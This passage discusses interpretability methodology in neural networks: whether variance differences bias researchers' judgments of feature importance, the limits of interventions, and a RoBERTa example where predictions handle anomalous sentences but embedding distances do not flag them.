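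One could also object that "bias" is the wrong word, because the differences in variance reflect real differences between the computations and affect, for example, how large a disturbance the network can withstand. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but they reply that the differences still bias the conclusions of researchers who treat variance as a measure of importance.

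Interventions don't fully solve the problem either. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on by first looking for strong signals, so they may never test a feature that barely changes the vectors. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying behavior as completely as possible and then looking for what in the network accounts for it.

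For anomalies, this means starting with the errors that a model demonstrably handles well, whether or not they produce a large distance. For example, Li and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentences about unlikely situations. Its predictions nearly always favored the expected word, but the vectors' distance from ordinary text picked out the odd sentence no better than guessing. Someone who looked only at the distances would have had no reason to search for the information behind those predictions.
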